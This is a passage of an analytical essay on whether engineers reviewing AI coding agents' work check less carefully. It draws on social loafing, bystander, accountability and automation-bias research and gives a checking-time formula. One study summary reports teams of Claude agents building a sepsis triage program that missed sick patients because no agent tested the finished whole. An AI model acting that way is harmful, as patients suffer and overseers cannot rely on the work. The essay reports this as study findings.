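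The two findings are hard to reconcile fully. Ability may explain part of the difference, since Kerr's partner could have done better. But the co-worker who announced low effort was also unwilling rather than unable, and people compensated for him. They believed their task had implications for intelligence, so they probably cared more about the result than the people pumping air did.

The engineer has little cause to feel exploited by an agent that writes poor code, so if she cares about the product, she seems more likely to compensate for the agent than to loaf. But if a colleague sends her an agent's code without having read it, she could well feel like a sucker, and any loafing that followed would be a response to the colleague rather than to the agent.

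### A formula for checking time

So far, "worth the effort" has been only a loose idea. An illustrative formula makes it possible to say how many minutes of checking a given belief would justify. Suppose the reviewer spends *e* minutes on an output and chooses *e* to make this quantity as large as possible:

s·p·L·(1 − exp(−k·e)) − c·e

Here *p* is the chance that the output has a defect, and *L* is the loss if the defect escapes. The reviewer feels a share *s* of that loss as her own, where *s* is 1 if she treats all of it as hers and 0 if she doesn't care. Her search efficiency is *k*, and *c* is the value of a minute of her time. The part in parentheses is the probability that she finds a defect if there is one. It rises quickly, then levels off, because in each further minute she finds the same fraction of whatever she has missed so far.

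The symbols correspond roughly to the links in the Collective Effort Model. Search efficiency connects effort to her own performance, and *p* determines how likely her performance is to change the output. *L* is what the group stands to lose, and *s* connects the group's outcome to hers.

After *e* minutes, one more minute brings an expected benefit of s·p·L·k·exp(−k·e) and costs *c*. She should stop when the two are equal, which gives

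e* = (1/k)·ln(s·p·L·k/c)

If s·p·L·k is smaller than *c*, even the first minute isn't worth it, and e* is zero.

For example, let *k* be 0.2, so a defect takes five minutes to find on average. Let *L* be 600, so an escaped defect results in ten hours of lost work, and let *c* be 1, so each minute of checking counts as one minute of work.

| Error rate *p* | Felt share *s* | Minutes of checking | Defects found | Escaped defects per 100 outputs |
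|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 12.4 | 92% | 0.83 |
| 5% | 1 | 9.0 | 83% | 0.83 |
| 2% | 1 | 4.4 | 58% | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 9.0 | 83% | 1.67 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 17% | 1.67 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer spends about a third as long and finds a much smaller share of the defects. The number of defects she misses stays the same because she reads until the chance that a defect remains undetected has dropped to c/(s·L·k), which is 1 in 120 here. With a better agent, she starts closer to that point and reaches it sooner. If the agent's error rate is below 1 in 120, she should approve its work unread.

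Independent researcher Lijo (2026) published almost the same calculation in *Counting the Bandages*, using a detection curve from Bernard Koopman's search theory of the 1940s. Lijo also counts the time to repair each defect the reviewer finds. Allowing ten minutes per repair raises the point at which checking stops being worthwhile only from 0.83% to 0.85%. Lijo interprets this to mean that, as long as checking is still worthwhile, a better AI system makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the number of defects left in it.

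Industrial engineers have applied this kind of reasoning to factory inspectors for decades. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* describes seven studies in which speed and accuracy traded off similarly whatever the product, and gives a method for finding the most economical speed. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) balances the cost of time against the cost of errors for an inspector who searches at random.

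### Economy and loafing

The table shows why less checking is poor evidence of loafing. A reviewer who faces a 5% error rate and feels the whole loss spends nine minutes checking, and so does one who faces a 10% error rate and feels half the loss. Both find 83% of defects. The first reviewer sensibly checks less because errors are rarer, while the second lets through twice as many defects as she would if she felt the whole loss. With these numbers, halving either the error rate (*p*) or the share of the loss a reviewer feels (*s*) cuts checking time by about three and a half minutes, so the time alone doesn't show which one fell.

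Even a rise in escaped defects doesn't prove that *s* has fallen. If her time becomes twice as valuable, *c* doubles, which has the same effect in the formula as halving *s*. This could easily happen to an engineer with a long queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show mathematically that when tasks pile up, it becomes rational for reviewers to let more drafts through unchecked and to spend less time on most of the drafts they do check, because each minute of checking delays every task behind it. This would look like loafing from the outside, but the reviewer may care as much as ever. Her employer could fix the problem by giving her fewer changes to review, but that wouldn't help if the cause were a feeling that the losses belong to someone else.

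A low *s* isn't necessarily loafing either. An employee may feel only half of a loss that falls mainly on customers, even if she wrote the code alone. It is loafing only if *s* falls because she is working with others. *Effort And Performance* offers some evidence that this happens between people. In that experiment, group members who shared an outcome but couldn't communicate made significantly less effort than people deciding alone, whereas groups that could communicate did better than either. But an agent doesn't bear half of a loss as a teammate does, so it isn't obvious that working with one should lower *s*.

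Relying on other checks is sensible only if they work. Tests that the agent has already run affect *p*, because they remove some defects before the engineer starts. A later check by a colleague reduces the expected loss from anything the engineer misses. If the colleague catches half of those misses, the engineer should act as if *L* were 300. Then 1.67 defects per 100 outputs will get past her and the colleague will stop half of them, so 0.83 will reach the product, as before. More will reach it if the colleague eases off because the engineer has already checked. Experiments with second inspectors test whether people do this.

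### When the reviewer misjudges the error rate

The reviewer doesn't know the agent's true error rate, *p*, so she acts on a guess. Suppose *p* is 10% but she thinks it is 2%. She checks for 4.4 minutes and finds 58% of the defects. She misses 4.17 defects per 100 outputs, five times as many as if she had guessed correctly.

In the formula, *s* and the checker's estimate of *p* appear only multiplied together. Someone who underestimates the error rate by half therefore checks for the same number of minutes, and misses the same defects, as someone who knows the rate but feels half the loss. One way to tell them apart is to give both the true error rate, since only the person who underestimated it should then check more.

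Lijo calculates that a reviewer who underestimates the error rate tenfold, but still checks a little, spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task and loses about 33 minutes once the extra defects are counted. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes, so excess caution does less harm.

Her own reviews should help her correct the estimate if she checks at least a little. If she expects a 2% defect rate and reads for 4.4 minutes each time, she would expect to find about one defect in 100 outputs. If the true rate is 10%, she will find nearly six. But if she thinks the rate is below 0.83%, she won't check at all, so she will never learn from her reviews that she is wrong. Lijo calculates that showing with 95% confidence that checking is no longer worthwhile would take 352 fully audited drafts of the same kind without a single defect.

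### Where the formula is too simple

The formula treats *k* as fixed, but *k* probably varies, because people tire and some defects are far harder to see than others. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors, so *k* might fall as agents improve. If *k* drops from 0.2 to 0.1 while *p* is 2%, the best checking time falls from 4.4 minutes to 1.8, and escaped defects double to 1.67 per 100. More defects would then escape per output with a better agent, even if no one loafed.

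Reading may also never reveal some defects, for instance when the code correctly follows a specification that is itself wrong. Bartolucci and Vivo include a floor for such errors in their equation. If 2 of the 10 defects in every 100 outputs are undetectable by reading, a fully committed reviewer will let 2.83 defects through, and it would be a mistake to blame her for the difference.

The number of outputs matters too. An agent that makes code easier to produce also produces more of it, so total escaped defects can rise even if the number per 100 outputs stays constant. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate, but still makes 50% more harmful approvals.

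Other assumptions matter less. The formula assumes that each output has at most one important defect and that the reviewer decides in advance how long to read. Lijo also tried a version in which the reviewer stops at the first defect she finds. Escapes then fell slightly as the AI's error rate rose, from 0.84% at an error rate of 2% to 0.60% at 30%, so they were only roughly constant. With differently shaped detection curves, the simple relation between error rate and checking time no longer held, but overtrust never reduced escapes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also lets the worker decide whether to use AI at all, which the formula does not. A reviewer who thinks checking would take too much effort could write the code herself.

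The biggest question is whether people adjust their effort this way at all. Some evidence suggests they do, at least in the right direction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming an agent's code as a decision that weighs effort against benefit, and cites research in which people engaged more with AI output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. In the formula, these changes would raise *k* and the felt loss.

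Evidence from factory-style inspection is less favorable. Drury and Chi (1995), in *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, had ten students inspect printed circuit boards under different defect rates and costs. The students stopped after one or two complete scans, the best policy under the researchers' economic model. But when they were looking for a single fault, only the type of fault affected when they stopped. Defect rates and costs made no difference, although under the formula they should change the time spent.

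Lijo had AI reviewers check AI-written briefs against company filings. Reviewers given the drafter's true error rate checked more when the rate was higher, but they switched between checking almost nothing and checking almost everything. When given a rate ten times too low, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. These results are not direct evidence about people, but they agree with Drury and Chi's on one point, that reviewers may add effort in whole passes rather than minute by minute.

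If the engineer also chooses between a skim and a full read, her scrutiny will drop suddenly at some point as she feels less responsible. Suppose the skim takes five minutes and the full read takes fifteen, with an error rate of 10% and the other numbers as before. The full read is better until *s* falls to about 0.52. Below that she should switch to skimming, and escaped defects jump from 0.5 to 3.7 per 100 outputs. An experiment that made reviewers feel slightly less responsible might therefore find no effect on their checking, even though a slightly larger change would have made them switch to skimming.

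## When being judged raises effort and when it suppresses it

People in loafing experiments try harder once someone can judge their individual work, but people in brainstorming experiments suggest fewer ideas when they fear judgment. An employer who wants careful reviews could read the first result as a reason to grade the engineer's checking and the second as a reason not to.

The results concern both evaluation potential and evaluation apprehension. A situation has evaluation potential if someone could identify a person's contribution and compare it with a standard. Evaluation apprehension is the fear that such a situation may or may not produce. The fear usually makes sense only when the potential exists, which fits Diehl and Stroebe's finding that outside judges reduced output only when people expected personal assessment. But someone who expects to do well can be open to evaluation without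 fearing it.

Evaluation potential mostly changes how hard people try, while evaluation apprehension changes what they are willing to say. Brainstorming scores mix the two, because a person who thinks of ten ideas and keeps six to herself gets the same score as a person who thinks of only four. An engineer reviewing code likewise has to notice a possible defect and then object to it. If she searches carefully but doubts what she finds, she may reject no more changes than a colleague who never looked.

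### A name and a standard

Williams, Harkins and Latané showed in 1981 that effort depends heavily on whether anyone can identify each person's contribution. They had people shout alone and in groups, as in the earlier noise experiments, but varied whether participants believed the equipment could measure each person's noise. People who believed their own noise was always measured shouted hard even in groups. Those who believed it was never measured made less effort both in groups and alone. An engineer whose checking nobody ever judges is in a similar position to this second group, whether she reviews an agent's code or a colleague's.

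However, being identifiable raises effort only when people think their work can be compared with others'. In 1985, Harkins and Jackson asked people to list uses for an object, and separately varied whether they believed their individual lists could be identified and whether they believed their co-workers had the same object. Identifiability raised effort only when people believed everyone had the same object. If each person has a different object, ten uses might be excellent for one and poor for another, so knowing who wrote a list isn't enough to tell whether that person tried.

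An approval in a code repository identifies the engineer who gave it, but her manager usually can't judge how carefully she checked the change because he doesn't know which defects it contained when she opened it. He also can't easily compare her with her colleagues, because they each review different changes.

Defects that turn up later provide a rough, noisy standard for judging reviewers. Suppose one change in twenty has a defect, a careful reviewer catches 90% of them, and a careless one catches half. Over 100 changes, the careful reviewer misses 0.5 defects on average and the careless one misses 2.5. Even if every missed defect were eventually found, the careful reviewer would have at least one on her record about 39% of the time, and the careless one would have no more than one about 28% of the time. In practice, some defects are never found, and others surface months later, when nobody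 remembers who approved the change.

People can be their own judges. In *The Contribution of the Potential for Evaluation to Coaction Effects*, Szymanski, Garczynski and Harkins (2000) report that people perform better when either they or the experimenter can evaluate their work than when no one can. Having both kinds of evaluation works no better than having one. Harkins and Szymanski (1989) found that people stopped loafing on pooled work if they could compare the group's result with a standard. One of their two experiments used an optimizing task, which, like code review, depends on accuracy.

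These results suggest that an employer could get most of the benefit by letting the engineer find out what she missed, without showing anyone else her score. They also suggest that a team might respond to a figure for the defects it missed, even if nobody traced them to individuals. But both depend on knowing what the reviewers missed, which requires the same standard that the manager lacks.

### What the judge counts

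Harkins's group ran a more direct test of Diehl and Stroebe's idea that the effect of being judged depends on the standard people think they have to meet. They asked some people to list as many uses of a common object as possible, and others to list uses that were as creative as possible. Under each instruction, some people expected their own list to be evaluated, and others expected their ideas to be pooled anonymously. People asked for many uses did better when they expected evaluation, but people asked for creative uses did better when they were anonymous.

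So expecting to be judged can help or hurt people on nearly the same task. Code review partly resembles both versions. The engineer needs persistence to get through 400 lines, as people do when they list uses, but she also needs to imagine how the code could fail and to voice suspicions that may turn out to be wrong. What her employer chooses to count affects both.

The first is judged on speed. With an error rate of 5% and the other numbers as before, the formula for checking time gives 9 minutes per change if nobody times her. If being timed makes each minute matter twice as much to her, she spends 5.5 minutes, and escaped defects double from 0.83 to 1.67 per 100 changes. She may be working very hard to clear the queue, so this isn't loafing in the ordinary sense.

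The second reviewer's manager counts escaped defects. If that makes each one feel twice as bad to her, she reads for 12.4 minutes and lets through 0.42 per 100. The employer wanted this effect, but if nobody counts the sound changes she sends back, she can get it with less effort by rejecting anything that looks slightly odd. Rejecting everything would give her a perfect record without reading anything.

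The third reviewer's manager counts false alarms, meaning objections to changes that were fine. To see what this does, suppose she has finished reading and thinks there is a probability *q* that the change has a defect. A false alarm would cost her *A*, and an escaped defect would cost her *M*, which is s·L in the earlier formula. Objecting has an expected cost of (1 − q)·A and approving has an expected cost of q·M, so she should object only if

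q > A/(A + M)

If a reviewer's penalty is 30 for a false alarm and 600 for a missed defect, she should object whenever she thinks a defect is at least 5% likely. If the penalties are swapped, she should object only if she is 95% sure. If she thinks a defect is 40% likely, she would object in the first case and approve in the second, even though she had read the code equally well in both.

This is where apprehension matters most in review. The third reviewer may work harder to confirm a fault before she mentions it, so the objections she makes will probably be good. But looking for faults mainly gives her doubts that are risky to voice, and she could also avoid making a bad objection by approving everything unread.

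If a manager counts both defective changes that were approved and sound changes that were rejected, reviewers can't score well by approving everything or rejecting everything. This requires someone to know which changes were defective, for example by planting errors.

### Accountability and automated advice

Before language models existed, psychologists were already studying whether people check a machine's advice more carefully when they may have to answer for the result. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an early experiment that used a simulated flight task. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the same line of research, describes the task. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Some also had a computerized aid that alerted them to events that needed a response. These students knew that the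 aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges were always right.

People using the aid could make two kinds of mistake. They could miss a problem because the aid didn't mention it (an omission error), or follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it (a commission error). The engineer makes an omission error if she overlooks a bug that the agent's tests didn't catch, and a commission error if she accepts the agent's statement that it has fixed something when the code shows otherwise.

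In one study that Skitka reports, half of the 80 students had an automated aid, which failed to flag six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. They still responded correctly to more events overall than students without the aid, because it was usually right.

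In the 2000 experiment, Skitka and her co-authors varied what students were accountable for. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for response time or the joystick task didn't have this benefit. This is good evidence that it matters what people are judged on, because all the accountable students expected questions about their work, but only some of them checked the aid better as a result.

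A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared when they were held accountable.

One doubt about such studies is that the researcher was in the room acting as an authority, which few reviewers experience at work. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) had 40 people play a simulation with an automated partner and no experimenter supervising. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half thought nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions.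 So behavior differed even without supervision, though sharing resources in a game is very different from looking for errors. Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, which is a serious gap when the job is to review changes every day for years.

The effect of accountability also depends on whom people expect to answer to. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. If they do know, they can adopt the audience's view. An engineer whose manager is enthusiastic about the agent and eager to release its work knows that approving the work will please the manager. Accountability could also bias people against relying on an algorithm. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh,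 Lambert and Ulla expected that learning about an algorithm's high but imperfect accuracy would increase people's reliance on it less when more was at stake in justifying a decision, because they would dwell on the imperfections.

*Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* (2026) proposes that accountability improves checking most when people expect that someone competent to judge their answer will ask how they reached a decision.

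*Psychological pathways* predicts this but has no data on it yet. If the prediction is right, asking the engineer to explain what she checked, and having an experienced programmer read the explanation, should improve her checking more than blaming her for defects that surface later.

### Experiments with current AI advice

Telling people they are responsible seems to do little by itself. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 physicians ten written cases each. For each case, the physician made a diagnosis, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise their own if the two differed. The groups differed in what they read about responsibility at the start and during each case.

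| Responsibility described to the physician | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| None described (control) | 59.2% |
| The physician's alone | 59.6% |
| Shared equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Prompts about responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they were solely responsible for a diagnosis made no detectable difference. This is less surprising if we distinguish responsibility, which is an obligation, from accountability, which is having to explain oneself to someone. Physicians probably assume they are responsible anyway, and the statement gave them no new judge or standard. The drop under equal responsibility fell just short of statistical significance, but those physicians' confidence matched their accuracy significantly less well than the control group's did.

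The prompts at moments of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. That is a large effect for such a small change, but its true size is uncertain because each group had only 24 physicians. Whether the prompts increased scrutiny is also unclear. Physicians who received them changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did, so they may have become more willing to accept good advice rather than better at catching bad advice. Liu and Wu didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt.

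The result would be hard to reproduce in code review. The physicians had worked out their own answer before they saw the AI's, but the engineer has no version of her own to compare with the agent's. She disagrees with the agent only after she has found something wrong, so a prompt triggered by disagreement would come too late to make her check the code.

Paying people for independent judgment is another way to change what they are rewarded for. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) first calculate when a rational person would follow an AI. Suppose working out an answer takes effort worth λ, a right answer earns γ and a wrong one costs β. She should accept the AI's answer unless her own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than λ/(γ + β). If the effort is worth a penny, a right answer pays six pence and a wrong one costs nothing, she should follow the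 AI unless her chance of being right is more than about 17 percentage points higher than the AI's.

Holstein and colleagues then asked 180 people to classify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes. For each image, participants saw the AI's label and its confidence, and chose whether to accept the label or answer for themselves. One group earned six pence for every right answer. The second group earned three pence for every right answer, plus three more if they had answered for themselves. The third group earned three pence for every right answer, plus six more if they had answered for themselves and the AI had low confidence.

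| | Right answers only | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Answered "independently" with the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

With a bonus on every image, people almost stopped accepting the AI's label directly, but they were no more accurate. Many seem to have chosen to answer for themselves and then entered the label they had just seen. Some participants said openly that they had done this for the money, though a matching label doesn't prove copying, since a person who looks carefully will often agree with the AI. An employer who rewards long reviews or many comments could easily get more of them without getting more scrutiny.

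Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus improved accuracy and the general one reduced it, and that both effects were statistically significant. But the differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small for an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people to detect. The significance probably comes from how the analysis weighted participants. The change in how often people accepted the AI's label is far larger and much more reliable.

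None of these experiments separates blame from the chance of being checked. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) plan to do so in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, using a forecasting task with about 400 people. They will vary who is blamed for the AI's errors, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. For the engineer, monitoring is the closest of the three to evaluation potential. A trial registered by Clemson University researchers, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, tests whether fines for wrong answers change how much people rely on an AI when they count objects in images.

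### Objecting to a machine's work

An engineer may find it awkward to send back a colleague's code. He may be more experienced, he may take it badly, and he will remember if her objection was wrong. A coding agent won't think less of her for a foolish question, so *A* in the formula for objecting should be lower with an agent, and she should be willing to voice weaker suspicions.

The closest evidence comes from moral judgments rather than code. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI's answers had little influence on participants when given without reasons, but answers with reasons changed their minds about as often as a human majority did. The researchers conclude that the reasons persuaded people and that fear of social consequences played little part. If so, an engineer reviewing an agent's code could feel much less apprehension about being judged and still agree too readily.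 The description that comes with each change also contains reasons, and she usually reads it before the code.

People may still feel some pressure from a machine, especially from several at once. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studies panels of AI advisers and asks participants whether the AI seemed pushy. An engineer who sees three agents approve a change could hesitate to object alone, even though none of them can embarrass her.

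A reviewer checking an agent's code can still be embarrassed in front of the people around her. Her manager sees how long changes wait for review, and the colleague who assigned the task wants it finished. If she holds up a release over a suspected bug that turns out not to exist, she has to explain the delay to them. Replacing a human author with an agent removes one person who might judge her, and how much that helps depends on whether she feared the author's judgment or everyone else's.

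When an agent writes the code, the reviewer also loses a judge who might have kept her careful. A colleague who knows his own code can tell when a review is superficial, for instance if she approves a difficult section in two minutes or asks about something the next line explains. He may know where the weak points are and notice that she missed them. This gives him at least a rough standard for judging how carefully she checked, which her manager lacks. She may find it easier to object to an agent's code, but she may also have less reason to look for problems.

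## Whether a model can share responsibility

The analogy with social loafing holds only if responsibility for the product feels divided, so it matters whether a model can share responsibility. If an engineer approves a colleague's code and it fails, two people missed the defect, and each can see the other as partly responsible. But if an agent wrote the code, the engineer may be the only person who looked at it.

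### Overhearing an emergency

The idea that people do less when others could also act comes mainly from research on emergencies. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each participant alone in a small room to discuss college life with other students over an intercom. The experimenter said he would not be listening. The other students' voices were recordings. One recorded student mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he became incoherent, begged for help and began to choke. Only his microphone was on, so the participant could not find out what anyone else was doing.

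| Who else the student thought could hear | Students | Went for help before the victim's microphone cut out | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One other person | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four other people | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who thought they were the only listener went for help within six minutes, but 38% of those who thought four others were listening never went.

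An engineer working with one agent is most like the student with one other listener, and the evidence is weakest for that case. These students were not significantly slower than those who thought they were the only listener. Hearing the other listener say he sometimes worked in an emergency ward also made no detectable difference, though only five students heard that version. Darley and Latané point out that anybody can fetch an experimenter. Finding a bug takes skill, so an agent's apparent competence could matter more in code review.

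Later research supports the general finding. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 effects from more than 7,700 participants and found an average effect of −0.35, on a scale much like the *d* used for loafing. If willingness to help follows a bell curve, about 64% of people who are alone are more willing to help than the average person with others around. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, which fits the theory that people recognize these faster and more clearly. By that reasoning, the effect should be relatively strong in code review, if it occurs there at all, because a bug in tidy code is easy to overlook.

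The bystander finding may not apply to a reviewer. Nobody had given the students the job of looking after the victim, whereas checking the change is the engineer's job. The students also knew that something was wrong and only had to decide whether to act. The engineer has to search for a problem before she has anything to act on, and searching is the part that takes effort.

Having more bystanders did not leave the victim much worse off in the end. If bystanders act independently and each has a probability *P* of helping, the chance that at least one of *n* helps is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. With the percentages in the table, the victim's chance of getting help before his microphone cut out is 85% with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five. Each person was less likely to act, but there were more of them. (Early on, numbers did not make up for the delay. After 45 seconds, a lone bystander had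 helped about half the time, and groups of five not at all.)

An agent that has submitted its work can't compensate in this way, because it won't look at the change again unless somebody asks it to. The engineer is more like a student who believes one other person is listening when the other room is empty, in which case the victim's chance of getting help is 62%.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

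Suppose an engineer approves an AI agent's change, and the change deletes customer records. The agent caused the error, but the engineer could have stopped it. Under her company's rules, she is answerable for it. Her manager might blame her, the firm that built the agent, or the colleague who assigned the task. She may or may not feel responsible for the deletion.

Only that feeling can directly affect how carefully she reads, and she has to have it before anything goes wrong. Rules and blame affect her scrutiny only if she is thinking about them while she decides whether to keep reading.

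People distinguish between these meanings. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), participants rated several kinds of responsibility for bail decisions and assigned some of them more to humans than to AI programs, whether the human or program advised a judge or made the decision itself. They also gave human decision-makers considerably more praise than AI ones, but didn't give human advisers more than AI advisers.

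When one named person approves a model's work, that person holds all the formal responsibility. A model can't lose its job or pay a fine, and it takes no share of a bonus. In the earlier example of a reward split equally among *n* members, adding a model leaves *n* unchanged.

Darley and Latané gave three reasons why a bystander might not help: the duty to help is shared among everyone present, any blame for not helping is shared too, and somebody else may already be helping. Their experiment doesn't separate these reasons. The first two don't apply well to an engineer who is the only approver and works with an AI agent that nobody can punish. The third does apply, since she may think the agent's tests have already caught any problems. But she could believe her own effort is unnecessary and still feel entirely responsible for the change.

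### Feeling responsible beside a machine

Some evidence suggests that people feel more responsible next to an AI than next to another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a bank's two-member lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The first member was human, and the second was either another human or an AI system. The story didn't indicate which one was at fault. In some versions, participants imagined being the first member.

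Participants rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the partner was an AI than when it was another human. The difference held even when people judged themselves. In the fourth study, those who imagined being the employee rated their own responsibility at 56 beside an AI and 45 beside a human. The researchers attribute this to people seeing the AI as less free to act otherwise, and so holding the human, who could have overruled it, more responsible.

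This is weaker evidence against the premise than it first appears. The participants already knew that harm had occurred, while a reviewer decides how carefully to check when nothing seems wrong. All four studies compared an AI partner with a human one, so they don't show how responsible people would feel alone, which is the baseline for loafing. A person could easily feel less responsible with an AI than alone, but still more responsible than with a colleague.

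We can use the checking-time formula to estimate how much this could matter by treating the ratings as the felt share of a loss, *s*, and keeping the error rate at 5% and the other numbers as before. A reviewer who feels the whole loss spends 9 minutes on a change and lets 0.83 defects through per 100 changes. With an AI partner (*s* = 0.56) she spends about 6 minutes and lets 1.5 through, and with a human partner (*s* = 0.45) about 5 minutes and 1.8. These figures are only an illustration, because a rating made after a disaster is not really a share of a loss that may never happen. But they show that a reviewer could check more carefully with an AI partner than with a human one, and still much less carefully than she would alone.

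Outside observers seem willing to assign a machine part of the responsibility. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed advice from a human or an AI. On a scale where 50 meant an equal split and higher scores meant more responsibility for the adviser, human advisers averaged about 38 and AI advisers about 35, a statistically significant but tiny difference. Participants did not punish people any less for following a human than for following an AI. If the engineer expects her manager to judge the same way, she can expect the agent, whether or not this makes sense, to be assigned almost as much responsibility as a human adviser would be.

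### Other people who could have caught it

Even if the model can't share responsibility, other people can. The agent's developers could have made it more reliable, a colleague wrote the tests, and another engineer may look at the code before release. All of them could act, so diffusion of responsibility in the original sense is possible among them.

tianpan.co's *The AI Bystander Effect* (2026) illustrates this with five teams that launch an AI feature together. One writes the prompt, another chooses the model, and the others handle the documents it retrieves, the safety filters and the plan for complaints. Three months later its accuracy has slipped. The example has no data behind it, but it describes a familiar situation, in which each team can point to a part it delivered on time.

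The law may not settle who is answerable either. Anita Srinivasan (2026), a law student, argues that the liability rules now under development assume a single agent, even though a user's agent may pass parts of a task to specialized agents from other companies. An engineer who approves the result could be formally answerable inside her firm while it is unclear who would pay for any damage.

Responsibility can also diffuse among AI agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had Claude models build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Some programs came from a single agent and others from a team of one manager and eight coders. The teams' programs tended to miss more sick patients. Whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The same behaviors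 explained much less on a second task, building a news recommender.

Each coder had its own module and tended to stay within it, even after seeing a problem elsewhere. This can explain the result without guilt or fear of punishment. The result matters to the engineer mainly because it affects what she can safely assume. Hearing that nine agents worked on a change could make her more confident that one of them tested the whole change, even though it may be less likely that any of them did.

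### Blame without control

Besides the risk that a reviewer feels too little responsibility, there is the opposite risk that a person is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human similarly protects the technology's reputation.

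One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had seldom practised. They made serious mistakes and received much of the blame. Elish asks how much control they had, given that automation had left them out of practice and then disconnected at the worst moment.

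An engineer with a long queue of 400-line changes could be in a similar position. Her name is on every approval, but she may lack the time or the knowledge of the codebase to find what is wrong. Elish's argument is about whether such blame is fair, but it also applies to effort, because fear of blame gives the engineer a reason to check only if checking is likely to protect her.

In the formula, blame increases the loss she feels when a defect escapes, while her ability to find defects is a separate quantity, *k*. With a 5% error rate, a loss of 600 and a minute valued at 1, checking stops being worthwhile once a defect takes more than 30 minutes to find on average, even for someone who feels the whole loss. Doubling the blame moves that point to 60 minutes. If she couldn't find the defect in an afternoon, more blame would barely improve her checking, and might teach her to reject changes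 she doesn't understand or to keep a record that she followed procedure. Smaller changes and better documentation would help more.

A reviewer in a crumple zone may therefore check poorly even though she feels very responsible. To her manager, she would look like someone who thinks the agent is responsible for the outcome. If the manager responded by reminding her that her name is on the approval, she would become more anxious but no better at finding defects.

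### A machine as a member of the group

People may loaf with a machine only if they think of it as a teammate. An early experiment suggests that it takes very little to make them think this way. In *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon had 56 people work on a problem with a computer. Those told that they and the computer depended on each other for their result came to see the computer as more like themselves, rated its information as better and conformed to it more. A shared team label without that dependence had no such effect.

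Nass and his co-authors didn't measure loafing. The effect they found could still weaken checking, because a reviewer who thinks more highly of the computer's information has less reason to search it for errors. But the cause would be trust in a teammate rather than loafing, since a person can trust a teammate and still work as hard as ever.

Experiments that did look for loafing have given inconsistent results. In *Social Loafing with Robots*, Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people work with either a human or a robot, either coactively or collectively. Performance was the same in all four conditions, but participants said they had made the least effort when working collectively with the robot. They also thought the robot had performed worse than the human, and evidence from human groups suggests that people might work harder to compensate for a weaker partner.

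Siemon and Wank (2021), in *Collaboration With AI-Based Teammates*, found nearly the reverse. Ratings of effort didn't differ significantly when the teammate was an AI, but people's contributions were shorter and less detailed. They may have been loafing, or they may write more tersely to a machine because it needs no greetings or tact. Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, also looked for loafing, and Paderborn University (2021) summarizes the result as a tendency to loaf and to cede responsibility to the assistant.

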